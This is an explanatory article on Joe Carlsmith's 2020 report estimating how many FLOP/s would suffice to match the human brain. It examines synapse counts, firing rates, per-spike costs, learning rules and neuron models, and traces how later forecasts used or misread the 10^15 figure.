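# Neuron and synapse counts in Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation

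## What did Carlsmith's report ask, and what does its figure of 10^15 FLOP/s mean?

In September 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does, and he estimated the answer in four ways. People had been making such estimates for decades, including John von Neumann in 1958. The best-known figure in Carlsmith's report is 10^15 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is a million billion basic arithmetic operations every second. He thinks it more likely than not that this is fast enough to match the brain, given the right software.

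Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks, because the answer affects its grants for reducing risks from advanced AI. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some arguments for estimating hardware requirements from facts about the brain. Carlsmith built on these arguments, broadened the project considerably, and presents the conclusions as his own, not Amodei's. Because his academic background is in philosophy, he relied on conversations with more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

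Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate of the brain's computation to help Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was estimating how much computation it would take to *train* a powerful AI system. That depends in part on how much it takes to run one. Older forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had instead used such estimates to predict when improving hardware would reach the level of the brain.

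### Some terms

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

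The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and his main calculation counts these events.

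His four methods are:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its task performance.
- The functional method takes the cost of an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole.
- The limit method seeks an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the physical minimum cost of erasing a bit.
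- The communication method infers computational capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

He gives the mechanistic method the most space and the most weight.

### Enough, as opposed to equivalent

Carlsmith asks how far the brain provides evidence that F FLOP/s, for some number F, is enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He defines a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a complex software problem and writing working code for it within an hour, and taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer. He means the tasks a generic human brain can perform, so F need not be enough to match a "superbrain" with peak human skill in every field. He calls a computational model task-functional if it matches a generic brain's performance, regardless of how it works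 internally.

So Carlsmith is looking for a budget that is big enough, which need not be the smallest that would work. He explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build one across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only such bridge you know of is an old one, so you study it. If it is brick, you can count the bricks; if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. Either way, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks is enough, but you wouldn't know whether a clever engineer could manage with 5,000, because you studied only one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

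One possible exception is any task that the brain performs nearly optimally while using most of its resources. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that there are at least some tasks like this. For those tasks, enough computation to run the brain's own method would also be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith mentions the idea but does not investigate it.

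People often talk instead about the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, but Carlsmith thinks this phrase has no clear meaning unless someone defines it. The number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge is unclear in the same way. His appendix sorts the possible meanings into four groups. The first is the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. The second also requires the system to resemble the brain internally. The third includes only systems that a realistic process of engineering or training could find. The fourth consists of looser analogies with computers, such as "operations per second".

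The requirement of resemblance is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough. Carlsmith illustrates this with the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that people understand completely, running the game Donkey Kong. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the game "the way the MOS 6502 does it" depends on whether a programmer imitates every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall architecture.

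Carlsmith also tests definitions of the brain's capacity by applying them to a V100, a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s. A good definition should give that figure. Simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take far more FLOP/s, so the compute needed to simulate a system at the lowest level fails as a definition. A better one is the minimum FLOP/s sufficient to do any useful task that a perfect programmer could get the machine to do. Carlsmith finds this promising, but it requires deciding what counts as programming a brain, such as talking to it or adjusting its chemistry directly. He finds none of the options particularly satisfying, so the body of the report keeps to the broader question of how many FLOP/s are enough.

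That question doesn't cover creating the software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard, or training it, which usually takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Carlsmith also assumes the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to use all its FLOP/s, but real projects often lack them. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation did not have the memory to hold all its synaptic weights, some 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every timestep. The question concerns only inputs and outputs, so a machine that met the standard might or might not have consciousness or moral status.

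### The stated probabilities

Three of Carlsmith's conclusions are easy to run together. They express his subjective confidence:

- More likely than not, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software.
- It is unlikely (under 10%) that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.
- For one particular type of brain model, his median estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run it is around 10^15.

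The last of these covers only models that do the brain's tasks and also resemble the brain in a certain way. Carlsmith calls this constraint "somewhat arbitrary and ill-specified". He chose this type of model because the mechanistic evidence bears on it most directly, and the further probabilities in the appendix apply only to it.

The median is consistent with the first conclusion. If some brain-like model can run on 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. So even odds for the brain-like model imply at least even odds for the general claim, and the possibility that other designs need less compute raises those odds.

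The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from the mechanistic method, chiefly from multiplying the rate of spikes through synapses by an allowance of 1 to 100 FLOPs for each. Carlsmith calls it plausible that budgets in this range are enough. He does not present the range as a confidence interval, and neither end is a bound. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale happens to be 10^15, which probably makes it easier to confuse the range with the probabilities.

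It is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is *necessary*, because proving necessity means ruling out every design that needs less, while one working example, or a good argument that one could exist, shows that the amount is enough. Carlsmith notes in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), that this asymmetry runs through the whole project. He also finds the case that smaller budgets would be enough more compelling than the case that larger ones are needed.

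Ten V100s would have supplied 10^15 FLOP/s in 2020. Carlsmith pointed out that hardware fast enough to meet his favoured estimates already existed, but that this did not mean AI systems as capable as the brain were coming soon.

### Earlier estimates of the same kind

Counting synapses was already the most common approach. Carlsmith's literature review covers several estimates that multiply a number of synapses by a rate of activity and assign some unit of computation to each event, including estimates by Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Max Tegmark.

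| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 synapse operations per second |
| Freitas (1996) | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits per second, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | about 10^17 operations per second |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP/s |

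The estimates span five orders of magnitude, but they use nearly the same method. Their synapse counts differ by a factor of 100 and their rates by a factor of 200. Differences in units explain some of the remaining spread. Bostrom allows 5 bits per signal, and Freitas gets down to 10^12 by counting 64 bits as one operation. Carlsmith sensibly concludes that the estimates all depend on the same method being sound. If counting synaptic events is the wrong approach, having five estimates based on it is no more informative than having one.

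Carlsmith's own estimate uses lower firing rates than most of these and allows more arithmetic per event. He also examines much more closely whether a model at this level of detail would perform the brain's tasks. The level of detail can change the estimate far more than any dispute about the number of synapses could. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate the brain at different levels of detail, and their figures ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neural populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for one of the random behaviour of single molecules.

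### How others have used the figure

The report was first used, as Open Philanthropy had planned, in Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. She then multiplies this by ten, to 10^16, based on her judgement of how sophisticated the neural network designs of 2020 were. This adjustment shifts the estimate from what would be enough in principle to what engineers might actually build, which Carlsmith treats as a separate question.

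For her neural network scenarios Cotra uses the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per second when it runs at human speed. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K and α describe how the amount of training data needed grows with P. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds the model has to run to get one useful piece of feedback. Cotra divides F by about 30 to get a P of about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. She cites Carlsmith's synapse counts and firing rates as one reason to expect a model to use each parameter between 0.1 and 10 times a second.

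The brain figure enters the formula twice, through F and P. If F rises tenfold, P does too, and the training requirement therefore grows by more than a factor of ten. Cotra still regarded the horizon, H, as her largest uncertainty. Her median training requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon.

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which she had estimated at about 30% a year but which turned out to be nearer 200%. According to the essay, keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed her forecast. The brain figure was therefore not the main cause of the error, although this is no evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is right.

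Carlsmith's report estimates how much computation would be enough to do the human brain's tasks, which is different from measuring what happens in the brain. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the same blog, introduced the report to a wide readership as an answer to how much computation the brain does, a natural reading that Carlsmith tried to prevent.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains a more consequential misreading. It says Carlsmith's four methods "converge" on roughly 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation occurring in the brain, but the entries in his closing table run from below 10^13 to 7 × 10^21. The functional estimates alone run from 10^12 to 10^20, and one comparison with a V100 suggests 10^14 or less. The figures from the limit method are meant as ceilings, so they could not converge with the others in any case. The range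 most likely comes from Carlsmith's summary, where he says that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough and that a need for more than 10^21 is unlikely. Presenting these two numbers as a range makes the amount he thinks is probably enough look like the minimum.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settle on 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which they place at the upper end of Carlsmith's range. Their arguments for going that high concern the complexity of single neurons and the computation neurons do between spikes, and do not depend on the misreading. This choice strongly affects their forecast. They assume that a chip delivering about 10^15 useful FLOP/s rents for $2.50 an hour. At that price, a machine equivalent to one human costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run if it needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and $2.50 if it needs 10^15. Their threshold for transformative AI is $25 an hour, and they give a 16% chance that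 running costs fall below it by 2043.

Estimates like Carlsmith's can also be used to count possible artificial minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects the total capacity of AI chips, sets aside a share for systems with mind-like traits, and converts that share into a number of individuals. In such a conversion, a figure like 10^15 FLOP/s would be the compute allotted to each mind. If that amount is sufficient but not necessary, some minds could run on less, and the same chips could hold more of them. Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they have experiences. Carlsmith's estimate similarly covers what a system does and doesn't address whether it feels anything.

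## How do synapse counts and spike rates give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s?

The mechanistic method starts from the signals that pass between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect how well the brain does a task only by changing the signals that the neuron sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. In the full report, which Coefficient Giving hosts, Carlsmith estimates the cost of modelling the signals at synapses by multiplying three numbers:

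FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike through synapse

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second (hertz, or Hz), and that each spike arriving at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOPs.

| Case | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOPs per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
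| Illustration | 10^14 | 1 | 10 | 10^15 |
| High end | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The middle row is only an illustration, and Carlsmith does not derive his 10^15 this way. Other combinations give the same answer.

The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude, of which one comes from the synapse count, one from the spike rate, and two from the FLOPs per spike. Even perfect measurements of synapse counts and firing rates would therefore leave a hundredfold range, because the FLOPs per spike depend on how much detail a model needs.

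The high end also combines the largest synapse count with the highest spike rate, and Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy supply may not allow both. He estimates the computation for learning and for firing decisions separately, and each estimate falls in about the same range as the one for synapses. Adding them might double or triple the total, which makes little difference to an estimate this rough.

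### Counting neurons and synapses

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who counted cells containing a protein marker of neurons in the brains of adult men. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify this figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty has little effect on Carlsmith's estimate, because using 61 billion in place of his round 100 billion would lower the total by only about 40%, whereas the number of synapses per neuron is uncertain by a factor of ten.

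Synapses are much harder to count because they start to decay soon after death and, at 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only with an electron microscope. Textbooks give 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives Carlsmith's 10^14 to 10^15. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for the whole brain. According to the report, the most precise estimates cover only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17%.

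In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers 10^14 synapses a much better guess than 10^15. He thinks the higher figure comes partly from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and partly from a calculation that treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell. Pyramidal cells are the main type of neuron in the cortex, and each has thousands of synapses.

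The regional counts support him. The neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, or about 10,000 for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which is the top of the textbook range. For the whole brain to reach 10^15, the 70 billion neurons outside the cortex would need about 12,000 synapses each. But 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which Byrnes says has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. The neocortex alone has more than 10^14. A total of 2 or 3 × 10^14 therefore seems more likely than either 10^14 or 10^15, and the research group AI Impacts suggests a similar range, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

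### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. Anthony Zador used 1 Hz, and Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10 Hz.

Carlsmith gives more weight to energy limits. Every spike lets ions flow across the neuron's membrane, and the cell then uses energy to pump them back. Lennie (2003) compared the energy each spike uses with the energy available to the human cortex and concluded that cortical neurons can average only 0.16 Hz. When he deliberately chose assumptions that understate the energy per spike, he got 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith's upper figure of 1 Hz is therefore close to an estimate that Lennie considered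 too high.

Recordings probably overstate the average firing rate, because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. Shoham and colleagues (2005) cite an estimate that over 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. This could explain much of the gap between firing rates from recordings and those estimated from energy budgets. If a tenth of the neurons average 4 Hz and the others hardly fire, the overall average is about 0.4 Hz, well within Carlsmith's range.

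Zanichelli and colleagues give higher rates, typically 0.5 to 4 Hz at rest in human recordings, many of them from patients, and 10 to 20 Hz or more in some cortical neurons during tasks. They also mention that energy budgets for the rodent cortex use 4 Hz. Those budgets assumed this rate based on earlier recordings in rats, whereas Lennie calculated a rate from the energy supply, so the 4 Hz is not a metabolic estimate that contradicts Lennie's.

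Combining their synapse counts and resting rates with Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike gives 5 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The low end is five times Carlsmith's, and the high end is four times his. An average of 10 Hz across the whole brain would raise the high end to 10^18. Carlsmith thinks 10 Hz is possible, but Lennie's estimate would have to be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

Lennie's figure is for the cortex, but Carlsmith applies it to every synapse in the brain. Some cells elsewhere, such as the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, are much more active. The formula also requires the average spike rate per synapse, which can differ from the average rate per neuron. Byrnes argues that weighting by synapses favours 0.1 Hz over 1 Hz, because the fast-firing cells are small.

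Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object to using the actual spike rate. They say that since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, counting only the spikes that occur underestimates the brain's computation a hundredfold. This is an argument for counting timesteps instead of spikes. Carlsmith counts no FLOPs for a synapse when no spike is arriving.

### The cost of one spike at one synapse

The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from a very simple model, which Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith. When a spike arrives at a synapse with weight w, the model adds w to the receiving neuron's voltage, V:

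V → V + w

Processing a spike at a synapse takes one addition. The spike either occurs or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply. Artificial neural networks usually need two operations per connection, because they multiply the sending unit's activity by the weight before adding the result. But that activity is more like a firing rate than a single spike, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two FLOPs per rate come to fewer than two per spike.

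The addition does not need to be very precise. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, compared with the 32 bits of a standard floating point number. Koch (1999) puts the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimate that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits. Other estimates for synapses go as low as a fraction of a bit.

This model's main omission is time. At a real synapse, channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and close over some milliseconds, so the effect of a spike rises and then fades. Two spikes close together can add up and make the neuron fire when the same two further apart would not. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows at least 40 FLOPs per spike for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar has in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise these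 effects easily or leave them out. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues include a response that rises and decays even in their simplest scenario for emulating a brain. Allowing more than 1 FLOP seems reasonable for a model that needs accurate spike timing.

Synapses are also unreliable. A spike may release chemicals from a given site less than 10% of the time at some synapses and more than 90% at others. Carlsmith doubts that this adds much computation, because the probability distribution appears simple and Paul Christiano thought that sampling from an approximation would take little compute. Many neural models leave out this randomness. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in computationally complex ways.

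Carlsmith sets his high figure at 100 FLOPs per spike. This covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves about 60 for complicated uses of randomness and anything else he might have missed. The figure is a generous allowance rather than a measurement, and it accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the final range. Research since then has done little to narrow this uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the computation that synapse models need has been studied far less than that of neuron models, even though synapses often account for most of the total.

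### Learning

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. In the brain they change with experience, and Carlsmith's question covers tasks that require learning something new, so he also has to count the FLOP/s needed for those changes.

Some changes in the brain are too rare to matter to the estimate. Adults grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, by most estimates. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appear and disappear over two weeks. Even if modeling each change took a very large number of FLOPs, these events would add little computation compared with the 10^14 spikes through synapses every second. But the strength of existing synapses can change much faster, and some of these changes depend on differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing. Carlsmith also points out that a slow change may depend on variables that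 need frequent updating.

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, so he looks at what various candidates would cost.

- Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, sometimes together with a reward signal. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.
- Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. The calculation runs backwards through the network and costs about as much as running it forwards, so learning roughly doubles the cost of a network with fixed weights. Researchers disagree about whether the brain could do this.
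- Benna and Fusi (2016) give each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not immediately overwrite old memories. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times the cost of a model with one number per synapse.

The upper figure of 30 may be too high. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) built an artificial system on this principle, adding 30 extra variables per synapse made it take only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Methods that also use the curvature of the error would take far more compute than ordinary gradient descent, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain uses them.

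Lennie's energy budget is weaker evidence of how much compute learning needs. More than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If compute were proportional to energy use, learning would at most double the compute needed for signalling alone. But Carlsmith recognises that a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

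Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse for learning. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador September 12 2019*, Zador expects a small number to be enough. Barak Pearlmutter's best guess was that learning doubles the compute needed. Eric Jonas was more doubtful because, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas September 17 2019*, he had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. He thought the estimates would change by multiple orders of magnitude if neurons store information in molecules such as DNA.

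Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The lower part of this range covers Hebbian rules and a doubling of the simple synapse model, and 100 more than covers the most compute-intensive version of Benna and Fusi's model. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. But he doesn't think ignorance alone justifies a higher estimate, because failing to rule out a high compute requirement is not a reason to expect one.

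### The argument over the cost per spike

Later writers have disagreed more about how much arithmetic each spike needs than about the number of spikes. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, multiplies 10^14 synapses by about 1 Hz and allows a single low-precision operation per spike, giving 10^14 operations per second. He thinks Carlsmith's figure of 100 FLOPs rests mostly on one outlier estimate, Sarpeshkar's, and is otherwise padding. This is a fair description of where the number came from, but it doesn't show that one operation is enough, since a single addition leaves out both the time course of the synapse's response and any learning.

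In a reply to Cannell, Byrnes said it was reasonable to defer to Carlsmith's central figure for now, but that his own best guess was less than 1 FLOP per spike for an algorithm adapted to silicon chips. His 2023 post explains why with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes expects programmers who understand the brain's learning algorithms to write them directly, without simulating neurons. He guesses that this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but admits that he doesn't justify that number. He considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI, and notes that one gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, can run at about that rate.

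Cannell accepted the figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but not the comparison with the card. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he pointed out that graphics chips reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, but most possible connections between nearby neurons in the cortex don't exist. A dense version of the network would have at least 10^15 entries, nearly all zeros, and updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Moving the weights in and out of memory would be a further bottleneck. He estimated that running the model would take about 100 of the cards, despite his low count of operations.

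Byrnes doubted that the brain's sparse wiring lets it do more thinking per operation. He compared the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and related concepts, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about a tenth of that. Cannell answered that if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the thought and the GPT-3 run take roughly the same amount of computation. Plausible spike counts are consistent with both 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, so the comparison can't show which system is more efficient.

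The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks Byrnes's figure is far too low. He estimates about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, while Byrnes's estimate implies about 1. He attributes his high figure to learning, and says it would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew. He pictures about ten variables in each compartment of a neuron, interacting in complicated ways and changing about 100 times a second. He argues that slow chemistry can affect what a neuron learns even if it is too slow to affect the neuron's next spike.

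With 10^14 synapses, davidad's figure gives 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. At the firing rates Carlsmith uses, davidad's figure equals 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, at least ten times the most Carlsmith allows for learning. The total stays within the range only because davidad uses the lower synapse count. The two estimates are not entirely independent, since Carlsmith interviewed davidad for the report.

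In a June 2024 update to his post, while discussing memory, Byrnes explained why he expects learning to take less computation. He guesses that the vast majority of spikes through synapses occur as the brain uses what it already knows, and that the cortex changes only where something is surprising. He thinks keeping track of unlikely hypotheses in case they turn out to be true matters less than 1% of the time. If davidad's learning processes needed simulating only 1% of the time, his 1,000 FLOPs would average 10, and the total would fall to 10^15 FLOP/s.

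Both men are guessing, but their disagreement depends partly on what a synapse does between spikes, which researchers could investigate. If its internal variables simply fade at a known rate, a program can wait for the next spike and calculate in one step how far they have faded. If they interact nonlinearly, as davidad suspects, there is usually no such shortcut, and the program has to keep updating them even when no spikes arrive.

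## What do the neurons add, and could the range be too low or too high?

Counting spikes through synapses covers the signals that reach a neuron, but not how those signals determine whether and when the neuron spikes. Carlsmith calls this process a "firing decision". In the full report, on the Coefficient Giving website, he estimates the compute for firing decisions by multiplying 10^11 neurons by the FLOP/s needed to run a model of one neuron, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which model is used.

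| Neuron model | Arithmetic | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOPs per 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 FLOPs per 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

A ReLU, a simple operation in many artificial neural networks, passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to produce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses a longer series of equations to describe how ions flow through the membrane. Carlsmith uses the ReLU for his low estimate and Hodgkin-Huxley for his high one, so firing decisions get the same range as synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He took the FLOP figures for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich and did not verify them.

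### Spikes and timesteps

In Carlsmith's estimate, neurons need as much compute as synapses, even though the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses. Barak Pearlmutter expected firing decisions to be "in the noise" because of this difference in number, but Carlsmith counts compute per spike for synapses and per timestep for neurons. A synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and needs no compute in between. The simulation updates each neuron at every timestep, whether or not it fires. With 1 ms timesteps, that is 1,000 updates a second, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as for a synapse, which offsets the smaller number of neurons.

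This mixed accounting has a precedent in Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' (2009) cortex simulator, which updates neurons at every timestep and synapses only when a spike arrives. Other experts update the synapses at every timestep too, which takes much more computation. At 1 FLOP per synapse per millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The simplest synapse model would then start at the top of Carlsmith's range, before he added anything for learning or for a more realistic synapse.

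Neurons might also need less compute than the table implies. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several timesteps and then compute all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar (2010) appears to count 1,200 FLOPs only when a neuron fires, which is the amount needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond. At Carlsmith's firing rates, this comes to about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, at least 1,000 times less than running the same model continuously.

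The length of the timestep also matters. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that some simulated networks synchronise correctly only with extremely short timesteps, and Carlsmith gives 0.001 ms as an example. But Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1 ms timesteps in his brain simulations, which perform tasks such as recognising numbers.

### How good does a neuron model have to be?

Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model, at 10^15 FLOP/s, a decent default. The obvious option that needs less computation is an integrate-and-fire model, which adds up its inputs and spikes when the total crosses a threshold. In its simplest form, it can't reproduce some common behaviours, such as a neuron firing more slowly as a stimulus goes on. Izhikevich's model can reproduce them with about the same amount of arithmetic, and Izhikevich seems to argue that it can do anything a Hodgkin-Huxley model can.

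Carlsmith's best guess is that Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be overkill, partly because simpler models often predict spikes fairly well. Brette and Gerstner (2005) used an extended integrate-and-fire model to predict 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 ms. Real cells are harder to predict. Gerstner and Naud (2009) describe a test in which a simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell and 82% of those of an interneuron.

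These tests are less informative than they look. Experimenters often inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the rest of the neuron does with its inputs. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions need to be, because in most of the brain nobody knows what task a given neuron helps with. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

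In a few small circuits, researchers do know what task the neurons perform. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control muscles. Single-compartment models, which give the whole neuron one voltage, reproduce these rhythms well. Networks with very different synapse strengths can also produce almost the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, says most models don't reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation. Carlsmith also recognises that the known successes may be the easy cases.

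Christiano also doubted that the extra detail matters, because he found it hard to describe any function for which a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would be a better building block than something simpler. Artificial neural networks do a great deal with very simple units, and swapping one kind of unit for another often makes little difference. Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the question, maybe a majority, would also call Hodgkin-Huxley overkill. But he found no consensus, and several experts he interviewed were agnostic or sympathetic to higher estimates.

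### Dendrites

All three models in the table leave out the neuron's shape. Most inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that carry signals to the cell body. Dendrites can also fire spikes of their own. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in living animals spiked at five to ten times the rate of cell bodies. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

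Dario Amodei suggested a reason why they might add little. Much of what dendrites do seems to amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear operation to the total. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these operations than there are inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear operation:

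- Without dendrites, the neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, for 1,010 FLOPs.
- With ten dendritic subunits, each one adds 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear operation, for 1,100 FLOPs. The cell body adds the ten results and applies a final operation, for another 20. The total is 1,120 FLOPs.

Ten subunits therefore raise the cost by only 11%. Even with one subunit for every input, the cost would rise about elevenfold.

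The comparison works only if the model without dendrites already uses 1 FLOP for every input at every timestep, but Carlsmith counts FLOPs only for spikes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs at 1 Hz receives on average one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP on his low estimate. Ten subunits that need updating every millisecond would add about 110 FLOPs, and hundreds of subunits would add thousands. Even so, running the entire 1,120-FLOP model every millisecond for 10^11 neurons takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Several experts he consulted thought a small number of subunits would be enough.

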